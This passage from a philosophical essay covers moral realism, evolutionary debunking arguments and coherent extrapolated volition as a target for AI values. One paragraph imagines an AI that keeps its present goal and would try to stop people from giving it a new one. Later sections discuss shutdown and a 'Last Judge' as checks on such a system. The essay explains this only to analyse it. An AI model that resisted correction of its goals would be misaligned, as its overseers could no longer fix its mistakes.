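The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended reliance on a human standard in a different way. His lecture *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, answers critics who call it "speciesism" to care more about humans just because they are human. Singer and others compare this preference to racism. Williams thinks the criticism often assumes that we could defend the preference only by showing that humans matter more to the universe. He says the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important to one another, and he sees no reason to be embarrassed by that.

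Judging from a human point of view doesn't limit our concern to humans. We can still condemn factory farming, because many humans care about what happens to animals. Williams is closest here to the application reading, on which humans must judge by standards they can understand and apply, though he also doubts that we could learn what matters from any other point of view.

Williams tests the idea with a story about aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They come to know us well and conclude that it would be better to remove us. Some humans might feel bound to agree, since the aliens judge more impartially than we do. Williams thinks the appropriate question to ask these people is "Which side are you on?" and that the rest of us could reasonably resist being removed.

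The Knobheads could ask the same question of any human who tried to save their children, so asking it can't show that we are right and they are wrong. Williams distinguishes racism from preferring humans. Racists seldom offer "he is white" as a complete reason and usually add false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people treat "she is a human being" as a reason that needs no support. But the Knobheads are equally open about their reason. They say that a Knobhead should have a knob, and don't pretend that the knobless are stupid or dangerous.

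Loyalty to one's own kind gives a better argument against the Knobheads. Their knobless children are Knobheads too, so anyone loyal to the whole species should protect those children. This argument works only if the Knobheads think birth makes someone a member. If they think membership depends on having a knob, they can say they are loyal to every member they recognise.

### How philosophers divide

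Realism about morality is the majority position among philosophers, at least as a label. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which put 100 questions to around 2,000 philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Another 13% gave some other answer. A more detailed question, with 1,024 answers, gave these results:

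| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism: moral facts are part of the natural world | 32% |
| Non-naturalism: moral facts exist but are not natural facts | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism: moral claims express attitudes and do not describe facts | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |
| Other | 18% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several positions. Parfit's later work defends a form of non-naturalism, so a little over a quarter of respondents chose the category closest to his view. The survey didn't separate Kantian from Humean constructivists, so it doesn't show how many would side with Korsgaard and how many with Street. The exchange about Williamson also shows that people can accept "realism" without accepting the kind of facts that would give Caligula a reason to stop.

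Internalists about moral motivation think that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, so Caligula could not sincerely judge his own aims to be wrong and feel no pull to change them. Externalists think that someone could make such a judgement and not be moved at all. Of the philosophers surveyed, 41% favoured internalism and 39% externalism.

### If we were the Knobheads

A survey of Knobhead philosophers might also find that a large majority are moral realists. Most of them would say that the duty to kill knobless children is an objective truth. Their agreement wouldn't be evidence for this duty if they all shared the same prejudice. We have to ask how we would know we aren't in their position.

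Schwitzgebel, who assumes realism here, thinks reflective equilibrium works only if people's stronger commitments are mostly their better ones. He adds a second species, the Hedons, to show that the opposite failing is just as dangerous. The Hedons at first judge that a rich, real life is better than constant mindless pleasure. Then they are won over by a simple, elegant theory on which only pleasure matters, and they conclude that they should destroy themselves and turn their planet into a paradise for happy cows.

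Suppose each species gives up whichever commitment it holds less strongly, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| | Strength of the judgement about cases | Strength of the opposing principle | What reflection removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobheads | 9 (knobless children must die) | 6 (do not kill harmless children) | The principle |
| Hedons | 4 (a real life is better than mere pleasure) | 6 (only pleasure matters) | The judgement |

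If Schwitzgebel is right that both species end up with the wrong values, no simple rule about which commitments to trust would correct both. If the Knobheads gave principles twice as much weight, the principle against killing would score 12 and win, but the same rule would make the Hedons even more confident in their mistake. Giving more weight to judgements about cases would help the Hedons but make the Knobheads worse.

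On a realist view, then, we could be Knobheads and have no way to tell. Disagreement may be the best warning sign. In the PhilPapers survey, 48% of philosophers thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, 26% thought only other animal products permissible, and 18% thought both wrong. If eating meat is our equivalent of the knob, philosophers have not established that it is wrong, but they do at least disagree about it. The dissenters may instead be our Hedons, who have given up a sound judgement for the sake of a tidy principle.

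Korsgaard's answer is more hopeful. A knobless five-year-old can already ask why she has to die, so she has, or is clearly developing, the reflective nature that Korsgaard thinks every agent must value. Any Knobhead could work this out without outside help, however strongly the whole society felt about knobs. But this answer is only as strong as the argument that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing everyone's.

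Street would say that if a prejudice really is consistent with everything else a person knows and values, that person has no error left to discover. But real people are nowhere near that consistent. A Knobhead mother who grieves for her knobless child has some value that conflicts with the killing. She might still accept the killing after thinking it through, but unlike Caligula, she has a value she could use to reason against it.

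On Yudkowsky's view, if we had been Knobheads, we would have used the word "right" to ask their question, and we might have answered it correctly by killing the children. Humans can discover that they have misunderstood their own question. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* gives the example of someone who sees a slave being whipped and thinks nothing of it, but then goes home, imagines himself in the slave's place and decides that slavery is wrong.

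Schwitzgebel's Knobheads have made this sort of discovery unusually difficult. They kill knobless children at about five, so nobody has grown up without a knob and told them what it is like. A Knobhead who suspected something was wrong could start by hiding some of the children and listening to them as adults. If the prejudice persisted even after that, Korsgaard could still offer an argument and Parfit could still say the Knobheads were mistaken, but Parfit would have no further evidence to show them.

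## Favouring kin and group: whether evolved values are suspect

The Knobheads struggled to find their error by reflecting, because they reflected with the same prejudice they were trying to examine. They might do better to ask where the prejudice came from. Humans can ask the same about their preference for their own family and group. Most parents would save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, and most people do more for members of their group than for outsiders. Natural selection plausibly favoured both tendencies because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, and some critics think this origin makes them suspect. These critics are making what philosophers call a debunking argument, which holds that a judgement loses its support when its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

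### What selection would favour

A gene can spread by leading its carrier to help relatives, who often carry copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that selection favours such help when rB > C, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely they are related. Suppose that helping costs the helper one surviving child and gives the recipient three more:

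| Recipient | r | rB | Does selection favour helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No |
| Stranger | about 0 | about 0 | No, unless the stranger is likely to return the favour |

An impartial judge who counted every child equally would help in all three cases, because three children are more than one. People don't do this calculation before helping a sister, but selection would have favoured feelings that roughly matched it.

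Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists judgements that are common across times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return good treatment. The opposite judgements are just as conceivable, but hardly anyone makes them. Creatures that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have killed their own young and died out. Street similarly explains the tendency to treat outsiders worse by arguing that people who had it gave most of their help to relatives or to those most likely to return it.

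Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding their young, and that these tendencies later shaped the judgements people put into words. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a belief about children. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different. Street is sceptical about the details of this evolutionary story, but her argument depends only on its outline being right.

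### The Darwinian dilemma

Street uses this history against moral realism, in five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say whether selection's influence had anything to do with the independent truths about value that they believe in.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our values are probably off track.
4. If selection did lead our ancestors towards those truths, realists must say that grasping the truths helped our ancestors reproduce, which is a poor scientific explanation.
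5. Realism is therefore in trouble either way.

In support of the third step, Street compares relying on selection to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tide steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck, and the more possible destinations there are, the less likely that is. If every question about value had two possible answers and selection favoured one regardless of the truth, we could expect to be right about half the time. With ten possible answers, it would be about a tenth of the time. Street thinks the number of conceivable values is huge. A realist can object that some conceivable answers, such as that torture is good, were never serious candidates. But that objection relies on moral judgement, which the argument calls into question.

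Realists might also hope that centuries of careful thought have corrected the distortions that natural selection introduced into human values. Street replies that people can only test their values against other values, as they do in reflective equilibrium. If selection distorted most of them, the values people use as tests are mostly distorted too.

The fourth step compares two explanations of why people came to value their children. Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs, which Street calls the tracking account. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which valuing children spread because parents who valued them looked after them. The value prompts care rather like a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it needn't be true to do so.

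Her explanation doesn't need independent moral truths. It also makes clear how evolved values helped our ancestors, whereas it is hard to see how noticing moral truths would have helped them in the way that noticing predators did. And it covers values that the tracking account can't easily explain. If selection gave people insight into moral truth, it is odd that it also gave them a strong tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many now think is wrong.

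Street's constructivism avoids the dilemma. If truths about value depend on what people value, evolution helped determine those truths by shaping people's values, so it is no coincidence that the two match. Yudkowsky's fixed question would avoid the dilemma too, but Street doesn't count views like his as realist, because creatures like the Knobheads could fix a question of their own in the same way.

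### The forbidden forests

In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) uses an invented value, one that readers don't share, to test whether a value's origin can discredit it. In the year 2988, humans meet the Transarcturians, whose science and ethics resemble ours except that they feel obliged to stay out of certain forests. When asked why, they say only that the forests are forbidden. Human scientists find lead under the forests and infer that it was once radioactive thorium. The radiation would have caused mutations in sperm and eggs, so selection favoured genes that kept their carriers away.

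Koon thinks that once the Transarcturians learn this, they are no longer justified in believing they have a duty to stay out. He extends this reasoning to human morality in general. Selection shaped our moral sense mainly to help small groups cooperate, not to detect moral truths. This gives us reason to think it unreliable unless another source of evidence can confirm its judgements, and none can. So if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. The origin of eyesight, by contrast, is a reason to trust it, because animals that saw food and predators accurately did better.

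The example is persuasive, but it is an easy case. The Transarcturians can give up their belief about the forests and still use the rest of their ethics to decide what to do, whereas someone who distrusts the whole moral sense has no ethics left to use.

### A common cause for values and moral truths

The most popular realist reply to Street, defended by writers including David Copp and David Enoch, proposes a third factor that both helped a value to spread and makes it correct. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, explains the reply with an example like this. Suppose a colleague says she will stay at home sick tomorrow, and she does. Her intention caused both your belief that she would stay at home and her staying there, and neither of those caused the other.

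Feeding children keeps them alive and spares them suffering. These effects helped spread the judgement that parents should feed their children, and on most moral views they also make feeding children right. Selection could therefore have led people to a moral truth even though no ancestor benefited from recognising it as true.

The forest case has no obvious third factor. Koon asks readers to assume that the radiation wouldn't have caused harmful disorders in anyone's children, so whatever made the aversion spread gives nobody a moral reason to stay out of the forests. This may be why debunking seems to work so well there. But Koon's argument requires independent evidence that our moral sense is reliable, and a realist who says that an act is right because it spares children suffering is already relying on that sense.

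Berker reports two similar objections from Street. One is that evolution also influenced the judgement that a given fact makes an act right, so the dilemma applies to that judgement too. The other is that third-factor explanations beg the question. Street thinks they are like trying to show that my eyesight is reliable by looking at six chairs and noting that I judged there to be six. The fact that creatures unable to detect solid objects would have kept running into them is better evidence, though I rely on my senses to know that too.

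This objection has some force, because creatures with very different values could give the same kind of explanation. If humans had evolved like lions, a man who killed another man's infants could say that this made room for his own, which explains both why the practice spread and why it is right. A third-factor explanation shows that a realist's beliefs about ethics and evolution are consistent, but not that our values are correct rather than those of the lion-like people.

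### Berker's criticism of Street

Berker thinks Street conflates two problems. He considers the evolutionary one fairly easy to answer, because she uses "tracking" in two senses. Street says realists who reject the tracking account must believe that selection pushed our values away from the truth or in no particular direction. This follows if tracking means only that selection tended to make our values match the truth. But her scientific objections apply to a narrower claim, that selection did this because grasping the truth helped our ancestors reproduce. Third-factor theorists reject that narrower claim but accept that selection tended to make our values match the truth.

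He also finds the adaptive link account incomplete. If valuing children helped only by getting parents to feed them, it is unclear why selection produced the judgement that children are valuable as well as the urge to feed them. The urge alone would presumably have required fewer resources.

The other problem is how to justify relying on our most basic ways of forming judgements without using them in the justification. Berker calls it one of the most difficult problems in philosophy, but he thinks evolution adds little to it and giving up realism doesn't solve it. On Street's constructivism, what Ann has reason to do depends on what Ann values, so she will usually be right about her own reasons. But her opinions about what Ben has reason to do are true only if they fit what Ben values. Street could explain this fit by saying that evolution gave Ann and Ben similar values, but that would be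 a common-cause explanation much like the one her opponents give.

Constructivism still seems to have the easier task. Ann can ask Ben what he values and discover that she was wrong about him, whereas nobody can check an opinion against an independent moral truth in this way. However, Berker also points out that even if the dilemma is sound, it doesn't show that realism is false, because realism could be true while people know almost nothing about what is valuable. Street calls this possibility implausible but doesn't argue against it.

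### Condemning group loyalty and sparing compassion

Most people who criticise group loyalty as an evolved prejudice don't want to give up the rest of morality. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call an argument against particular values local and one against a whole domain, such as morality, global. They give several examples of local arguments. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not universal benevolence. Joshua Greene thinks that values based on duties and rules are less justified than those based on consequences. François Jaquet traces the preference for our own species to tribal tendencies and concludes that it is unjustified.

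Compassion, however, plausibly evolved too, and so did other values that these critics usually want to keep:

| Value | Plausible reason it spread | What a critic of group loyalty usually does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the group | It directed help to relatives and to people likely to repay it | Rejects it |
| Care for one's own children | More of them survived | Keeps it |
| Compassion | It led people to protect children and allies | Keeps it |
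| Returning favours | It sustained useful cooperation | Keeps it |

All four values spread because they helped people leave descendants. If this origin discredits group loyalty, it discredits the others too, so the critic needs another reason to treat them differently.

Universal benevolence may not be an exception. Selection would hardly favour helping strangers who will never repay the help, but people may well have arrived at universal concern by extending a compassion that did evolve. And a value gains no credibility from lacking an evolutionary explanation. Street mentions the conceivable judgement that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it, which is absurd even though selection didn't favour it. Anyone who defends universal benevolence needs a positive reason, such as that one person's suffering matters as much as another's. The callous slaveholder rejected that principle,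 and the history of evolution doesn't supply it.

Knowing a value's origin can still help someone who already has a standard. Suppose a manager is choosing between her nephew, whose ability deserves 7 out of 10, and a stranger, who deserves 8. If she adds two points for family without noticing, her nephew wins by 9 to 8. Learning that people evolved to favour relatives gives her a good reason to check her scores, because her job is to hire the abler applicant. If she rescued her nephew from a fire before rescuing a stranger, she would be acting on the same evolved tendency, but most people would not say she had made a mistake. The cases differ because, when hiring, she has accepted a standard that excludes kinship.

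Dale and Saad think selective debunking could also cause trouble for an AI system built to act on human values. If its developers train it to reject the preference for our own species because that preference comes from tribal feeling, the system might apply the same reasoning to the special importance of friends and family. Keeping debunking arguments from the system during training would also be risky, because a capable system could find them later and change its values after its release. Even unsound arguments pose this danger, since a system could act on them too.

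### Errors outside the conditions people evolved for

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, proposes that AI systems trying to learn human values use a definition from evolutionary psychology, on which human values are the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. He thinks this is clearer than coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal about what humanity would want after further reflection. The evolved preferences include a liking for parks and mild weather, a wish to benefit oneself and one's family, and the compromises, such as fairness, that allow unrelated people to live together. These preferences leave many outcomes unranked, so quite different societies can be compatible with them.

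Dearnaley hopes the theory will also explain when people get things wrong. Selection adapted our ancestors to hunting and gathering in Africa, where a strong taste for sugar and fat was useful. In a modern city, the same taste leads to diabetes and heart attacks. He thinks something similar happens when people give moral weight to an AI. The instinct to do so developed for dealing with other evolved beings. He says applying it to something people built is like trying to drink from a mirage.

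A mismatch of this kind shows that a preference no longer has the effect for which selection favoured it, but not that the preference is a flaw. Contraception prevents sex from leading to children, and adoptive parents spend years caring for a child who doesn't carry their genes. Most people don't regard either mismatch as an error, though they do regard eating too much sugar as one. They object to the sugar because they want to stay healthy, which means they are judging one desire by another. Similarly, someone who cares about any being that can suffer could accept Dearnaley's biological claims and still care about an AI, if it could suffer.

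Dearnaley accepts much of this. He says he is describing human morality, not prescribing one, and that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle whether to respect people's present tastes or the tastes they would have if they were fully adapted to modern life. In hard cases he would ask what people would want if they knew more and had evolved further, though perhaps only up to a limit. Someone would have to choose that limit, as with how far to improve Carlsmith's imagined selves.

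The choice also matters for group loyalty. Hostility to outsiders is plausibly as much an adaptation as fairness within the group. Dearnaley extends fairness to everyone, arguing that global trade has made humanity a single society. A nationalist could accept the same account of how fairness evolved but extend it only to people in their own country.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson, who accepted that our descendants' values would differ from ours, now worries about what is driving the change. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he says that rapid changes in cultural norms "are not mostly driven by reason" and blames the process of cultural evolution.

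He explains the mechanism in *Our Big Oops*, a blog post. People copy one another's behaviour, and in the past, groups with harmful customs tended to lose out to their neighbours. Hanson compares this process to steering a car, which stays on the road only if the driver's corrections keep up with the bends. He thinks the conditions for steering culture have worsened:

| Condition | 300 years ago | Now |
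|---|---|---|
| Speed of outside change | Slow: population doubled about every 1,000 years | Fast: the world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One dominant elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility are the main pressure left |
| Change from within | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who change norms |

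Technology and business methods still improve because individuals and firms can easily try something different. Norms are harder to vary because people put pressure on anyone who departs from them. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk Hanson gave in 2024, he thinks selection between cultures matters more than selection within them, and he believes the same is true of species.

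With little selection to correct them, norms may change at random, like those of the society whose values changed by coin toss. Hanson thinks they may also drift back towards the habits of hunter-gatherers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, work, religion and childbearing.

His main evidence is falling fertility. He also finds it plausible that drift explains rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and excessive spending on education and medicine. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish would dominate within a few centuries, because they have been doubling every 20 years, fast enough to turn a million people into a billion in 200 years.

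Low fertility is the strongest of this evidence, because a population that stays below replacement must eventually shrink. But it doesn't show that drift is the cause. Contraception, pensions that replace support from children, and better careers for women could all have lowered birth rates through choices that people would endorse on reflection. The other evidence is weaker. For instance, Hanson must already have a standard for how much medical spending is enough before he can call it excessive. His forecast also assumes that, for centuries, the religious groups will keep their high birth rates and most of their children will stay in the group.

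### Whether fitness can be the standard

*Our Big Oops* anticipates a reader who doesn't care whether her behaviour is adaptive as long as it achieves her other goals. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants must have descendants who survive that long. A charity has to stay solvent to do any good, but solvency isn't the measure of a good charity. Hanson's argument is a good reason to treat fitness as a similar constraint, but it doesn't make fitness the measure of good values.

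Suppose two cultures start out equal in size, and women have an average of 1.5 children in one and 2.5 in the other. If nearly all the children grow up and stay in their culture, each generation is about 0.75 times the size of the last in the first culture and 1.25 times in the second. After ten generations, the small-family culture has shrunk to 6% of its original size, while the large-family culture has grown ninefold and makes up over 99% of the combined population. Most people would then hold the large-family culture's values even if that culture kept slaves, so the spread of values doesn't show that they are good.

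Survival can make a good way of life better overall, but it also makes a bad one worse. Suppose someone scores three ways of life by how good each generation's life is, and adds up the generations:

| Way of life | Score per generation | Generations it lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent but short-lived | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Modest and lasting | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Cruel and lasting | −3 | 50 | −150 |

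The modest way of life beats the excellent one because it lasts, which supports Hanson's concern about survival. But if we judge only by how long each lasts, the cruel way of life ties with the modest one, so the scores per generation have to come from some other standard.

Hanson himself relies on a standard other than fitness. He says that greatly reviving poverty, war and disease might help to restore selection, but at "obviously severe costs". If fitness were the only standard, these would be bad only to the extent that they left people with fewer descendants in the long run.

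Anyone who uses fitness as a standard must also say whether they mean the fitness of a norm or of its holders' genes. A norm that favours long careers and small families can spread quickly through schools and films even though the people who adopt it have few children and so pass on fewer of their genes. Celibate monks and nuns have passed on their values for centuries without having descendants, by recruiting other people's children.

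A fitness standard would also count group loyalty as a good value if selection favoured people who helped relatives and allies before strangers. By that standard, a woman would have a flawed value if she chose to have one fewer surviving child so that a stranger could have three.

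## Which human values an AI should follow: extrapolated values and an external floor

People can live by the values they have while disagreeing for centuries about whether values should be judged by reflection, fitness or something else. Someone who builds a powerful AI system can't put off the question in the same way, because they have to give the system some goal, and a goal copied from present values could make the faults in those values permanent.

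Suppose an AI picks whatever action leads to the highest score by its present goal, and expects the future to score 100 if it keeps that goal. If people gave it a new goal, it would work towards something else, and the future might score only 20 by the old one, so it would try to stop them. People who hold V have the same reason to resist V′, but human values still change because people grow old, lose arguments and raise children who disagree with them.

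### Greeks who have to program an AI

Yudkowsky first proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates the danger with ancient Greeks who must program a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. But suppose these Greeks have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and suspect they may be wrong about something themselves. They would then want instructions that don't bind everyone to their errors.

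The obvious instructions fail. If the Greeks let the AI's goals change at random, nothing makes the changes improvements. If they tell it to do what is right, they haven't given it a question it can compute. They could ask it to predict what people will think in a thousand years, but its own actions would affect the answer. Even if it did nothing, people might by then have tampered with their brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss. The Greeks need a way to recognise improvement without naming the values it should lead to. Arbital suggests counting a change as an improvement if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

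Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone should give an AI present human values. In Ethical Systems' *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that these values "aren't all that great". He points out that people wreck their environment for short-term gain, take pride in their prejudices, sometimes support terrible leaders, and came close to nuclear war in the 1960s. Each of these is a fault by values that most people also hold, such as wanting their children to survive.

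He would prefer an AI with ethically good values. But he expects philosophers to still be debating what those are when superintelligence arrives, and admits that a compromise between their views might look much like an average of present values. His other suggestion is to let AI systems develop their own values, as children do. He thinks children's values are often better than their parents', and that children have a right to form their own in any case. But human children start with tendencies that most humans share. An AI that started out caring only about paperclips might reflect freely for years and only refine its interest in paperclips. An AI that develops its own values would therefore still need a good starting point, which is what the Greeks were looking for.

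Builders could instead make an AI that accepts correction from the people in charge of it. This prevents permanent mistakes only if those people notice them and want to correct them, and powerful people often prefer advisers who agree with them.

### What CEV extrapolates

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions. His name for what a person would want in those conditions, as opposed to what they decide now, is their volition. The conditions have four parts:

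| Suppose people... | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B | He would ask for box B |
| thought faster | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks | After another week's thought, they would prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear |
| were more the people they wished they were | Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it | With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan |
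| had grown up further together | People form many of their views by talking to others | The AI predicts those conversations too, and doesn't imagine each person alone in a padded cell |

Only the case in the first row is like Alfred's mistake about his robot puppy. In the third, Fred's wish to stop hating takes priority, just as most people side with Harriet's wish to be kinder. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to determine which of their desires the AI extrapolates, which is circular in the way Carlsmith described.

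He also distinguishes extrapolations by distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree if someone explained the result. At a medium distance, Fred would agree only after a long education, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

CEV, a plan for an AI, has a counterpart in metaethics. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* claims that when someone asks what is right, the answer is whatever an extrapolation of their own mind would produce. The closest earlier ideas are reflective equilibrium and theories of ideal advisers such as Railton's. On this theory, if a trustworthy AI told Anna that she would give up beef after thinking for long enough, she would have learned something about whether eating beef is right. As with Yudkowsky's fixed question, a drug that changed her values wouldn't change the answer.

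### Combining billions of people

CEV doesn't simply follow the majority. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but if preferences were weighted by strength, 10 people opposing something with a strength of 8 would outweigh 60 people wanting it with a strength of 1, by 80 to 60. This calculation assumes that different people's strength of feeling can be measured on a common scale, which V and V′ lacked.

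In Yudkowsky's original version, extrapolated wishes can stop something more easily than they can make it happen. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably be a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

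If people's extrapolated wishes diverge, an AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should leave their options open. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would likely object to being killed by an AI that makes paperclips, so CEV should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so CEV should let them choose their own. If the AI can't extrapolate humanity's wishes reliably, Yudkowsky wants it to ask a programmer or shut down safely.

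Leaving people's options open works well when a choice affects only the person making it, as with pizza, but less well for eating meat, which also affects animals. If extrapolated humans were evenly divided about factory farming and the AI therefore left everyone free to choose, the farms would stay open. One side would get what it wanted, and the animals would be no better off than if nobody had objected.

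### Whose volitions count

Arbital proposes to extrapolate the values of every living human, weighted equally, and gives reasons not to include other mammals. One is that if people ought to care about mammals, extrapolated humans would discover this and protect them, whereas including mammals from the start couldn't be undone if it was a mistake. Another is that extrapolated animals might have alarming preferences, such as ruling the world and making other animals suffer.

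As Arbital admits, the same reasons would justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. If the builders ought to care about everybody else, their extrapolated selves would discover that, and everybody else might have alarming preferences. The case for including all living humans is therefore that they can protest or withdraw support if the project ignores them, and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary people could agree on without a fight. Infants and isolated tribes can't protest, but leaving them out would be unfair, and they will live in the future that the AI shapes.

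One reader on Arbital doubts that this boundary stands out. Others might prefer to count everyone who has ever lived, to count every creature whose values an AI could plausibly extrapolate, or to weight people by their current influence. The reader adds that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which makes it a poor way to avoid conflict with them.

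Both points seem right. The political argument gives a reason to include people who could cause trouble, while the argument for including infants appeals to fairness. Someone who thinks fairness extends to pigs can ask why pigs are left out. If the Knobheads built a CEV, they might extrapolate only the values of those they recognised as proper Knobheads, and the knobless five-year-olds would have no say. The builders of a CEV therefore have to judge which beings count before they extrapolate anyone's values.

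### If most people turn out to be bad

Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20% of people would care about kindness once their values were extrapolated. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, an outcome he calls "a real possibility". The voters themselves wouldn't be harmed, because the victims wouldn't exist yet.

His first reply to people who call humanity rotten is to ask what they are comparing it with. The idea of something nicer comes from a human mind, so CEV can extrapolate that idea too. This reply applies the argument that every standard is human to AI, and it has the same gap. Somebody must hold the standard by which the 80% are rotten, but perhaps only the other 20% do. In that case, CEV would extrapolate their standard, but the 80% would outvote them.

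Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was uncomfortable that a majority could override rights that people regard as inalienable. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them. He refused to write any into the starting procedure, and said that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He thought programmers could fairly keep the power to stop the process, but not to direct it. For example, they might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

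A Greek judge might have been horrified by a future without glorious deaths and stopped an AI that was working perfectly. But if nobody had checked the outcome, a faulty AI could have turned the Greeks' world into paperclips. Yudkowsky expects even a good future to horrify us in some way, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge therefore can't use horror to tell whether the AI has malfunctioned or has discovered that present values were wrong, which is the symmetry problem again.

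Arbital later set out a more elaborate safeguard:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and they accept or reject the first result without changing it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out whatever in them would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power.
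4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down.

Arbital calls the third step poetic justice, because anyone who thinks it acceptable to ignore others has no grounds to complain when others ignore them. That is a fair answer to a selfish majority, but the contributors use their own extrapolated values to decide when to apply the rule, so the standard then comes from the people who built the AI.

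Giving more weight to strong feelings is meant to protect decent minorities, such as people who care a great deal about animals. Depending on how the AI combines wishes, a spiteful minority might benefit even more. In one method, representatives of different people bargain, and if they can't agree, a randomly chosen person gets total control. Suppose 1% of people would create hell for everyone else. The rest rate hell at −100, a good future at 1 and nothing at all at 0. For them, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing at all. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not doing harm. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw, and Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023 that it rules out random control as the starting point for bargaining.

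### Who sets the procedure

People who disagree about values might still agree on a method. In an example from Arbital, one scientist thinks an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would reject a compromise with an exponent halfway between theirs. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence.

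Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers who fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, since he wouldn't do it. They might instead advise him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate a version of himself that knew more, and to include the whole world. Yudkowsky then follows the advice he would give them.

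The scientists' agreement is easier to justify than the one between the programmers and the atheist, because an electron's mass doesn't depend on either scientist. The programmers may expect extrapolation to lead everyone to Islam, while the atheist expects it to lead everyone away from it. Both sides then have a reason to agree, but there may be no independent fact to show which was right. The agreement also works only among people who doubt their own values, because someone who is certain of his has no reason to let others correct them through extrapolation.

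Yudkowsky concedes that different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion, and that programmers' choices could shape the future even if they try to be fair. He would accept this if any of the endpoints was a good place to live. But whether it is good depends on the values of whoever is judging it.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that calling an AI aligned with human values requires saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Developers, users, regulators and people affected by a system often want different things, so a system can serve one group perfectly and still be misaligned for another. He concludes that this is mainly a problem of governance, in which institutions have to keep negotiating who counts and what is good enough, and the people affected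 need ways to contest the result. This approach avoids choosing one procedure permanently. But the institutions must still decide whose complaints to uphold, and a society of Knobheads could run them smoothly while rejecting every complaint from a knobless child.

### Yudkowsky's later view of the proposal

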